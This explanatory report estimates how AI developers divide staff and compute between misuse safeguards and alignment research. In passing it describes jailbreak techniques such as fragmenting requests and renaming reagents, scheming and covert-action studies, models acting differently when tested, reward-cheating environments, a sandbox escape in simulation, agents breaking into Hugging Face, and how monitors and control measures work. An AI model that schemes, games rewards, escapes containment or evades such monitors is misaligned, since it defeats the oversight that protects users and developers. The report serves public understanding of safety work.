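# How Many People and How Much Compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Give to Misuse Safeguards and to Alignment Research: The Public Evidence

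## What safeguards teams and alignment teams do, and how their size can be known

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the GPT, Claude and Gemini models respectively, each employ people to make their models safe. Broadly, some of this work stops people from using a model to do harm, and the rest tries to make sure that the model pursues the aims its developers intended. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes much the same distinction between "human misuse", where a person uses AI to break laws or violate democratic values (in a phishing scam, for example), and "misaligned AI", where the system's behaviour departs from human values, instructions, goals or intent.

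None of the three companies appears to publish regular figures for the staff, money or computing power it gives to each kind of work. The public evidence comes from testimony, blog posts, filings, job advertisements and press reports, in which the same word often refers to different groups of people.

Safeguards work stops people from using a model to do harm, through usage policies, classifiers (models that read prompts or answers and flag or block those that break a rule), account enforcement and threat investigation. Trust and safety is the older name, from online platforms, for the policy, moderation and enforcement part of this work. Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) still uses both names, listing the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Alignment research is research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, and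 on detecting when they do not. Some safety staff do neither. OpenAI names a third category of failure, societal disruption, which includes rising inequality, and a company's total for "safety" may well include people who study it.

### A working week on each side

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Some write the usage policy and test it with outside experts on terrorism or child safety. Others monitor hacker forums and look for unusual spikes in account activity. Enforcement analysts review flagged accounts, decide whether a user broke the rules, escalate hard cases and tell the policy writers about gaps in the policy. Anthropic warns applicants for the analyst job that they may have to handle urgent cases at weekends and on holidays.

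One task for such a team is building a classifier that blocks requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains how it was built. Staff first write rules in ordinary language for what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. They then generate artificial training examples from these rules and train the classifier on them. In tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%.

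Some attackers then adapted by breaking a harmful question into fragments, scattering them through code and asking the model to put them together and answer. Others got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. The team rebuilt the system with two stages. A probe, a small classifier that takes little compute and checks the model's internal activations instead of its text, now screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that checks the question and answer together. Testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The team also has to avoid blocking harmless questions, such as those from biology students. Over a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

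An alignment team's work is closer to that of a university laboratory. In another job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic seeks people to build and run machine learning experiments. Sample projects include training a model to subvert the team's safety techniques, to test how well they hold up, and writing scripts that generate test questions. The results contribute to papers, blog posts and the company's safety policy.

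One example of alignment work is an experiment that tests whether a model deceives the people overseeing it. OpenAI ran one with Apollo Research, an outside research group, and published it as *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. It is hard to count, so the researchers counted a narrower behavior, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They built simulated situations and recorded how often each model did this. They then trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting, and tested them again on 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

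The main difficulty is interpreting the drop in covert actions. From outside, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same as one that has learned to hide it better. Models also behave better when they recognise a test. When the researchers edited such recognition out of a model's written reasoning, covert actions went up again. Both models are now old, and Google DeepMind has since moved this kind of test into its own internal code. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Gemini model gets a realistic coding task that also gives it a chance to weaken the safeguards meant to oversee it.

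The two sides may use resources in different proportions because safeguards work grows with the number of users. More traffic means more flagged accounts, more appeals and user reports, and more text for the classifiers to process, which for Claude already amounts to trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Safeguards work therefore probably needs a large operations staff and has high running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that computing costs limited the deployment of the first pathogen classifier. An alignment experiment costs about the same however many customers the company has, and its size depends on how many researchers and training runs are available. This difference is only a tendency, because an alignment technique used in a live product also has running costs.

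### Work that serves both ends

Much safety work is dual-purpose, serving both misuse prevention and alignment. Dangerous-capability tests are one example. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests for misuse risk by checking with government and industry partners how much the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues also built capability tests, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, but theirs measure two kinds of reasoning that they think a model would need to scheme successfully. The skills involved overlap, and one company policy may govern both. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers cyber and biological risks, has also included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards as research categories.

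Another example is the monitoring of agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic looks for misuse by customers who let Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can spot a click farm, which defrauds advertisers through thousands of clicks that each look innocent. OpenAI uses a similar method on its own internal coding agents, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the agents themselves. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reviews each session after it ends, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. An engineer who can build the first system can probably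 build the second.

Probes are the third example. The probe in Anthropic's pathogen classifier grew out of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, which companies often group with alignment. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that alignment researchers at Google DeepMind helped put probes against misuse into production.

Any two-way split therefore depends on the team boundary, the rule that decides who counts as a member of a team or category. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 work only on misuse, 30 only on alignment and 30 on things that serve both (the numbers are invented). The company could honestly report the split between safeguards and alignment as 70 to 30 or as 40 to 60, depending on where it counts the last 30.

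Real organisation charts are at least this untidy. Anthropic lists "Safeguards Research" among the topics of its Alignment Science team. Its Safeguards Research Team developed the first pathogen classifier, but the company filed the announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), under "Alignment" on its website. The same team produced the click-farm monitor, with policy and enforcement staff designing the human review, and the work appeared on the Alignment Science blog. One Anthropic job advertisement covers both kinds of work, asking for someone to "detect unwanted model behaviors and prevent disallowed use of models". Shah and Farquhar write that their team at Google DeepMind once did much of the company's work on severe risks, and that this work is now spread over a huge number of teams across Google. A count of any one team would miss most of it.

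### Headcount, staff time, payroll and compute

Even with the boundary settled, "how much" can refer to four different quantities, and reports often slide from one to another.

Headcount is the number of people assigned to a team on a given date. It is the figure people quote most readily, but it doesn't measure how each person spends the week. It may also leave out non-employees who do the work. For example, whoever fills the role in Anthropic's job posting *Enforcement Operations Lead* will manage outside content-moderation firms. Those firms' reviewers may not appear in any Anthropic staff count, which would make safeguards work look smaller than it is.

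Full-time equivalents, or FTEs, measure staff time, so one full-time person counts as one FTE and so do two half-time people. If the 30 dual-purpose staff in the invented company split their weeks evenly between safeguards and alignment, the company has 55 FTEs for safeguards and 45 for alignment. FTEs suit dual-purpose work better than headcount does, but somebody has to estimate the split, and some jobs have no true split. For example, an engineer improving a monitor that catches both dishonest customers and disobedient models is doing safeguards and alignment work at the same time.

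Payroll is what the staff cost, and it can differ a lot between two teams of equal size. In the Anthropic advertisements above, the lowest salary offered for the alignment post is higher than the highest offered for either enforcement post, and equity, which these figures exclude, may widen the gap. A comparison by payroll would therefore probably show a larger share going to alignment than a comparison by headcount would. Payroll would also normally exclude fees to outside moderation firms, though these are money spent on safeguards.

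Compute is the computing capacity used to train, test and run models, measured in chips, chip-hours or money. It can change quickly while the number of staff stays the same. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI has also written that it is exploring ways to use compute to improve alignment directly. If that works, headcount would be a poor guide to the size of the effort, because a small team with many chips could be a larger effort than a big team with few. Compute for alignment is also hard to separate from compute for other work, because a training run that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful.

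### Kinds of evidence, and what to ask of a number

One rough way to rank the evidence is by what the speaker risks by being wrong. Testimony under oath ranks first, because a witness who lies can be prosecuted and opposing lawyers can follow up on a vague answer. Securities filings are close behind. The main one is the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if it misleads them. Formal answers to regulators carry similar weight.

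Signed posts by team leaders rank lower because the writers know their teams well but choose what to disclose. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs, and they can be carelessly written. The Enforcement Operations Lead advertisement opens by describing an analyst who runs safety evaluations, then lists the duties of a vendor manager, probably because somebody reused an old introduction. Departures show that a team existed and lost people, but seldom how many remain. Press reports depend on sources the reader often cannot identify, and outside estimates depend on the estimator's counting rule. Figures that circulate on websites without a source rank lowest.

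The ranking is about honesty more than usefulness. A sworn answer may describe a team that broke up years ago, while a careful outsider may have counted last month. Four questions help with any figure, whatever its rank:

1. Who says it? Someone who ran the team or held its budget is in a position to know. A reporter repeating an interview is not a second source, and ten articles that trace back to one remark are still one remark.

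2. What boundary does it use? "Safety" can mean alignment researchers alone, or it can take in enforcement analysts, security engineers, policy staff and contractors. A figure without a boundary can only support a loose claim, such as that a team had more than a handful of people.

3. What date does it refer to? The date of the count matters here, not the date of publication. For a share of staff, both numbers have to come from about the same time, because an old team count set against a current company total will make the team look as if it had shrunk.

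4. What does the speaker gain from it? A company facing criticism, or trying to recruit safety researchers, gains from a large number. Someone who resigned in protest, or who is suing the company, may gain from a small one. Neither motive makes the number false, but a figure that embarrasses the person giving it deserves more trust than one that flatters them.

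## Staff numbers at OpenAI

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders. This is the best public figure for the company. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions.

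He said this under oath, but the public source is second-hand, a short item in Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reproduces that item. No transcript of the exchange seems to be freely available, and a reporter taking notes in real time can round a number or drop a qualification.

Kolter should know roughly how large the safety staff is, because his committee oversees safety, though he is an outside director and doesn't run any of the teams. He also had a reason to prefer a large number. According to Courthouse News, Musk's lawyers were arguing that Altman prevented the board from working toward the company's mission, and a large safety staff would help counter that argument. But a serious exaggeration would have been risky with opposing lawyers in the room. The figure also matches a Bloomberg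 tally from March, which Mentat reports as about 200 for OpenAI, although both numbers could come from the same source inside the company.

OpenAI's 200 safety staff are a small share of its workforce. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, puts that workforce at approximately 4,500 in March 2026, which would make the safety staff a little over 4%. The blog is a weak source. OpenAI was also hiring fast, so the true share in May, when the 200 were counted, was probably somewhat lower. The May count would be 2.5% of the 8,000 employees OpenAI reportedly planned to have by the end of the year.

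### The groups Kolter named

Kolter listed the safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy teams, along with other teams that focus on investigations. As far as the coverage shows, he did not give a staff number for any of them.

The alignment team is the easiest to classify as alignment research, because it helps train models in ways that "align with human values". The investigations teams probably do safeguards work, since an investigation at a company like OpenAI usually means finding out what someone is using an account for. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how staff investigate the most worrying accounts in more depth and how the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible threat to other people.

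Investigations can also concern the models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three safety employees OpenAI fired around the start of October had worked on the investigation into what the agents had done. Kolter testified before the attack, so he probably meant investigations of users.

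The Preparedness team is dual-purpose because its work under the Preparedness Framework includes dangerous-capability tests. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a job listing for the team's head covers threat models, capability evaluations and the thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release.

OpenAI's safety systems team works on guardrails, which are mostly safeguards work, and on evaluations, which can test for either misuse or alignment problems. Johannes Heidecke ran the team until July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists model alignment among the things his work covered, along with rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. The team therefore works on both safeguards and alignment, probably with a lean toward safeguards. Many outsiders would classify it as a safeguards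 group, although another company would call some of the work done there alignment.

The model policy team is also dual-purpose. It writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave, and part of that job is deciding what ChatGPT should refuse. For example, ChatGPT may tell a student about the history of a bombing but should not give working instructions for a bomb. The Spec also matters to alignment researchers, who need a statement of the intended behaviour before they can train a model toward it or check whether the model departs from it.

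The groups may also overlap. According to the job listing, the head of preparedness works in the safety systems organisation, but the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated Preparedness and Safety Systems as separate teams, alongside Security, Superalignment and Policy Research. If preparedness was still part of safety systems when Kolter testified, adding the two teams' headcounts would count some people twice. It is also unclear whether 200 is the sum of the groups he listed or a wider total.

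An illustration shows how much depends on the missing breakdown. Take Kolter's 200 as given and invent everything else. If the alignment team has 30 people, the ratio of all other safety staff to alignment staff is 170 to 30. If it has 60, the ratio is 140 to 60. The "other" staff include everyone in the dual-purpose groups, though, so let those groups have 80 people in both cases:

| Alignment team | Dual-purpose groups | Safeguards only | Safeguards to alignment, counting dual-purpose staff as safeguards | Safeguards to alignment, counting dual-purpose staff as alignment |
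| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 80 | 90 | 170 to 30 | 90 to 110 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 140 to 60 | 60 to 140 |

With these made-up numbers, alignment's share of the 200 runs from 15% to 70%. The last column is unlikely, because it counts every guardrail engineer in safety systems as alignment staff. Still, with a total of 200, alignment staff could be a small minority of safety staff or about half. To narrow the range, OpenAI would have to publish the size of the alignment team and an estimate of how the dual-purpose staff spend their time.

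### People the figure may leave out

The people most likely to be missing from these numbers are those who review flagged accounts. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has trained staff who assess what its automatic systems flag, and it also reviews appeals against bans. This work could plausibly occupy hundreds of people for a product as widely used as ChatGPT, but OpenAI gives no number.

None of the groups Kolter named obviously includes these reviewers. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* refers to the company's "integrity and safety teams", which suggests that integrity is a separate department. Online platforms often use "integrity" for staff who deal with fraud and abuse. If Kolter left integrity out, the figure of 200 covers people who study and build protections but omits most of those who apply the rules to individual users.

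Some of the reviewers may not be OpenAI employees. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has instructions for an "extended workforce" whose primary employer is another company. This shows that OpenAI uses outside workers, but not that they moderate content. The most promising source for a number is the reports that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to report on their human moderation resources.

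These counts probably leave out security engineers too, because OpenAI generally treats security as separate from safety, even where the two do the same job. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company expanded after the Hugging Face attack. Probes screen training runs that involve tools and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. Staff should then pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

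A security engineer who answers such an alert at night is guarding against OpenAI's own model. This work is much closer to alignment than to misuse prevention, but a count of "safety" staff may not include the engineer. The researcher who answers the same alert may spend the rest of the week making models more capable.

Counting the omitted account reviewers would increase the share of safeguards work, perhaps by a lot. Adding the security engineers would mostly increase the dual-purpose share, since the same defences stop human intruders from getting in and models from getting out. A larger total would therefore not establish the ratio unless it came with job descriptions.

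Since November 2026, some of the people examining OpenAI's models from inside the company have worked for other organisations. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. If all six work full time, that is two person-years of alignment work that a count of OpenAI employees would leave out.

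### Sizes of single teams

Mission Alignment is the only OpenAI safety team whose recent size is public. It had six or seven people when OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, according to press reports.

The team's closure, reported in February, probably removed few alignment researchers, if any, despite the team's name. Kolter described a separate alignment team at OpenAI three months later. Intelligibberish describes the closed team's task as ensuring that the company's work benefits humanity, which sounds more like a concern with the company's conduct than with how models behave. Gizmodo, however, took it for the apparent successor to Superalignment, the research team that OpenAI had set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Even if all seven of the closed team's members had been safety staff by Kolter's definition, they would have made up only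 3.5% of his total.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. The team is best known for OpenAI's promise to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time. No well-sourced headcount for the team seems to be public. The closest figure is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo counted people by the subject they worked on, so the 30 may well include staff from outside Superalignment.

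An OpenAI employee estimated that the company's research staff in 2022 included about 30 people in alignment, 100 in capabilities and 15 in policy. A similar breakdown for 2026 would be useful, because it would separate alignment from other work and come from someone inside the company. The figure of 30 is not a reliable estimate for 2026, because OpenAI has since grown much larger and has created and dissolved at least one major alignment team.

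For the preparedness team and the current alignment team, no stated size seems to be public at all.

Subtracting the teams that OpenAI has closed does not give a reliable estimate of today's staff either. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on AI safety, testified at the same trial that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research previously done by Superalignment and by AGI Readiness, a team that studied how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. The two accounts are consistent, because a team can close while half its members continue similar work elsewhere in the company. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this from a real cut.

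### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams within weeks of Kolter giving his figure. In July 2026 WIRED reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She was already vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

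Chen defended the change as a way to give safety staff more influence. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes his statement to WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In his memo, he also mentioned that OpenAI was training models much faster and had less time between releases. His argument has some force, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object. The usual counterargument is that a manager responsible for both research and safety may be reluctant to let safety work delay research.

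Whichever is right, the move made it harder to count safeguards and alignment staff separately. Before July, an outsider with an organisation chart could have compared the number of people in Heidecke's safety systems group with the number in Glaese's alignment group, as a crude measure of how OpenAI divided its staff between the two. Since July both groups have reported to Glaese, whose title also covers research, so a total for everyone under her might include people whose main job is to make models more capable. If safety work becomes more integrated with model development, as Chen wants, more engineers will work on both.

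A public dispute over the preparedness team began a month later, in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's report, as relayed by Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

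An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement word for word, so the two articles report a single denial. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

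Constantin notes that nobody disputes the division of the work by subject, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several leaders who report to the same head of safety still make up a preparedness team. In July OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year, but its denial in August named nobody in charge of preparedness as a whole, which supports the Financial Times' account. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves. That also fits OpenAI's account, in which self-improvement is one of the areas with its own leader. Most likely, the team lost its single head and perhaps its separate roster, while most of the work continued.

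Suppose the preparedness team had 20 people in June (an invented number), and in September all 20 were running the same tests from within other groups. The team would have shrunk from 20 to zero by the Financial Times' account, but stayed at 20 by OpenAI's. The company's total safety staff would be the same either way, so we can't tell from either report whether OpenAI's safety effort shrank.

The balance between safeguards and alignment staff could still appear to change even if everyone keeps the same job. For example, a biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge used to belong to a team that served both purposes. If she now works under a leader for biological and chemical risks, an outsider will probably count her as safeguards staff, and may count her colleague who studies self-improvement as alignment staff.

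Several people who could have compared the old and new structures have left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

Kolter's total seems to be the latest available as of the end of November 2026. OpenAI has since described more safety work but has not reported more staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model has to pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. People have to write and check the reviews and respond to the monitoring alerts, so the number of people involved has probably gone up.

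But some of the new work needs few people. OpenAI now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, for example by reaching the live internet or contacting agents they are supposed to be isolated from. In August the company said it expected models to soon do most of its security work. If that happens, OpenAI could do much more safety work with the same 200 people.

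## Staff numbers at Anthropic

Anthropic does not seem to have published a total for its safety staff, so outsiders have no figure to compare with Kolter's 200 for OpenAI. Only two of its safety teams appear to have a public headcount. Safeguards Research had ten members in 2025, and Alignment Stress-Testing had three in early 2024. Both teams were new at the time and did only a small part of the company's safety work.

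The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) to ask each company which teams work mainly on technical safety research and approximately how many full-time equivalents each team has. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, the frontier red team and safeguards, added "and more", and gave no numbers. It had not answered the July 2025 edition, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

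The institute asked about teams again for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that did not respond, and Anthropic is not among them. Anthropic's 2026 answer is therefore the first place to check for a newer figure.

Even a complete answer in 2025 would have left the balance of staff between safeguards and alignment unclear. The institute asked companies to count only researchers and research engineers, which leaves out most policy writers and enforcement analysts. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, which is different from separating work on misuse from work on misalignment. Its examples of product safety include both jailbreak prevention, which is safeguards work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models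 on people's ratings of their answers and began as alignment research.

### What each team does

| Team | Main work | Category | Stated size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Usage policy, enforcement, threat intelligence, classifiers | Safeguards | None found |
| Safeguards Research | Experiments on jailbreaks, automated attacks and monitoring | Mostly safeguards, some alignment | 10 (2025) |
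| Frontier Red Team | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Dual-purpose | None found |
| Alignment | Research on misaligned models, and training Claude | Alignment | 3 on Alignment Stress-Testing (early 2024) |
| Interpretability | Research on what goes on inside models | Mostly alignment | None found |

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, divides the work into similar categories: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These are areas of work rather than teams, and Anthropic expects many of the goals to need people from many departments. Each team's category in the table is therefore a judgement about what most of its members do.

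Most of the Safeguards team's work, such as writing the usage policy and investigating accounts, is about misuse. But some of its staff also talk with the people who fine-tune Claude about which behaviours it should learn. When Safeguards finds harmful answers, Anthropic may change how it rewards the model in training. An engineer who makes that change shapes the model's behaviour, which is close to what an alignment researcher does.

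Safeguards Research is harder to categorize, because it uses the methods of an alignment team mainly on problems of misuse. Anthropic announced the team in 2025, after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, its system for blocking jailbreaks. The team was to study jailbreaks, automated attacks and monitoring. Its subjects include best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many slightly altered versions of a harmful request until one gets through. To study this, a researcher can run a machine learning experiment and publish a paper on it, much as an alignment researcher would. The researcher writes a program that generates the variants, measures how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, and then tests whether a new classifier slows that growth.

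The same team also works on misalignment. Its monitoring research covers both misuse and misalignment, and its announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, lists control for low-stakes settings among its projects. Control here means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned.

Commenters on a 2025 hiring post by the then-new head of Safeguards, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, debated how much this overlap matters. One thought most people able to do the job could do more good by working on misalignment, partly because protections on Anthropic's product do nothing about other companies' models. The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment was very important but replied that Anthropic's protections do influence other companies, as they had influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind.

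Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the work could also help with misalignment. He thought someone who chose projects for that purpose could help about as much as someone on the alignment science team, although he would still advise most people worried about misalignment to join that team. If he is right, two engineers with the same job title on the same team could belong in different categories, and a team roster would not show the difference.

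A newer team, Safeguards Labs, works between research and engineering. It tests protections on past data and on part of the live traffic before they go into the product, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, a job advertisement online in April 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Research* page, the Frontier Red Team tests what models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous work. Its results matter for both misuse and misalignment. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it could do so for a criminal or, if misaligned, without being asked.

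Besides doing research, Anthropic's Alignment team builds training methods, environments and datasets for Claude, and shapes the persona that Claude presents to users. Training Claude to be honest is alignment work by most definitions, but making its persona pleasant to talk to is closer to product development, and the same people may do both. Counting everyone on the team would therefore probably overstate the number of people doing alignment research in the narrow sense.

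It would also miss alignment work that other teams do. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards during training, for roughly a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the freeze, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, and each environment's owner had to test and fix it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for some kind of problem.

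Anthropic then tested what such flaws can do to a model by deliberately training one on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in) and attacked other companies' systems. If the experiment is a fair guide, repairing the environments was in effect alignment work. But many of the people who repaired them have jobs building training tasks, and a count of the Alignment team would not include them.

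### Sizes that Anthropic's staff have stated

The Safeguards Research announcement is the best evidence of team size at Anthropic because it names every member: Mrinank Sharma, who led the team and has since resigned, and nine others. But the list is old, and the team was already recruiting when it published the list, so it is weak evidence of the team's size at the end of 2026. It is even weaker evidence of the size of the wider Safeguards organisation.

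Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team started with three people when Evan Hubinger announced it in early 2024: Hubinger, Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. Their job was to attack Anthropic's alignment techniques and show how those techniques might fail. Hubinger was also hiring more people for the team.

No recent figure seems to be public for the larger groups. Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Sam Bowman have led alignment or interpretability work at Anthropic, and any of them could give a good estimate for their own area. In his hiring post, the head of Safeguards mentioned openings at several levels of seniority but did not say how many people he already had. The roadmap's latest updates, from 19 October 2026, contain no staff numbers either.

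The sizes of some Anthropic teams are public. In a podcast interview recorded on 30 May 2024, the host from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, as the manager of over 40 people. Comparing that figure with the three people on Alignment Stress-Testing would not give the ratio of training staff to alignment staff, because Joseph ran a whole department, while Hubinger had just started one small team among several.

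The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety is unknown for the same reason. The company's securities filings can at best give the total number of employees, not the number who work on safety.

### Why author lists are a poor substitute

Counting the names on a research paper can greatly overstate the size of the team behind it, so author counts are a poor substitute for the missing headcounts. The Alignment Stress-Testing team's first big project was a study of models whose hidden deceptive behaviour survives safety training. The paper appeared at about the time Hubinger announced his three-person team, but it has about 40 authors, more than ten times the team's size. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, for example, worked at Redwood Research, a separate organisation. Sharma and Meg Tong were at Anthropic, but later appeared on the Safeguards Research roster.

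A more careful count would pool a year of papers, drop authors from other institutions and assign each remaining person to one team. This would remove the worst errors, but not all of them. Safeguards Research works with the Anthropic Fellows Program and with MATS, both of which place early-career researchers on supervised projects. A fellow may work on a project for months and be listed as an author without being on Anthropic's staff. Senior people may also be listed on many papers for which they only gave advice.

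Papers also leave out most operations staff. Analysts who review suspicious accounts, staff who answer appeals and engineers who keep classifiers running seldom produce papers. These jobs are much more common in safeguards work than in alignment research, so author counts will make alignment look larger relative to safeguards than it is. Including more papers would make the count more precise but would not remove this bias.

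### Why output is no guide to staff

Anthropic's research pages show 50 posts under Alignment, 38 under the Frontier Red Team, 35 under Interpretability and 28 under Economics. These counts are a poor measure of staff numbers, because one post may report a year's work by dozens of people and another a week's work by one. The roadmap is a poor measure too. Since October 2026 it has had a dated goal for safeguards but none for alignment, because Anthropic retired its old alignment goal while it considers what should replace it. The lack of a goal doesn't mean that its alignment researchers have stopped work.

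The output of safeguards work is easier to count, because Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. The January 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for the second half of 2025, and the July edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. The July figures were still the latest in late November.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Increase |
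| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million | 7.9 times |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | 7.7 times |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 | 25 times |

Anthropic almost certainly did not increase its enforcement staff eightfold when its bans rose eightfold. If each ban had taken a person five minutes (an invented figure), the bans of early 2026 would have taken 950,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in six months, so Anthropic would have needed about 950 reviewers, up from about 120 in the previous half-year. The company is very unlikely to have hired more than 800 people for this in so short a time. Most of the bans must have been made by software, which can make ten times as many with no new staff.

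Anthropic appears to rely heavily on automation to detect misuse and enforce its rules. In the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company says that classifiers power its detection and enforcement, but gives no number of human moderators. Of the 15,079 reports it sent in early 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, 12,614 came from automatically comparing files with databases of known images.

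The number of bans also depends on things other than Anthropic's effort. Claude may have gained users, or fraudsters may have become more active, and a single spammer can add ten thousand bans by opening ten thousand accounts. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, so the total includes people who did nothing harmful with the model.

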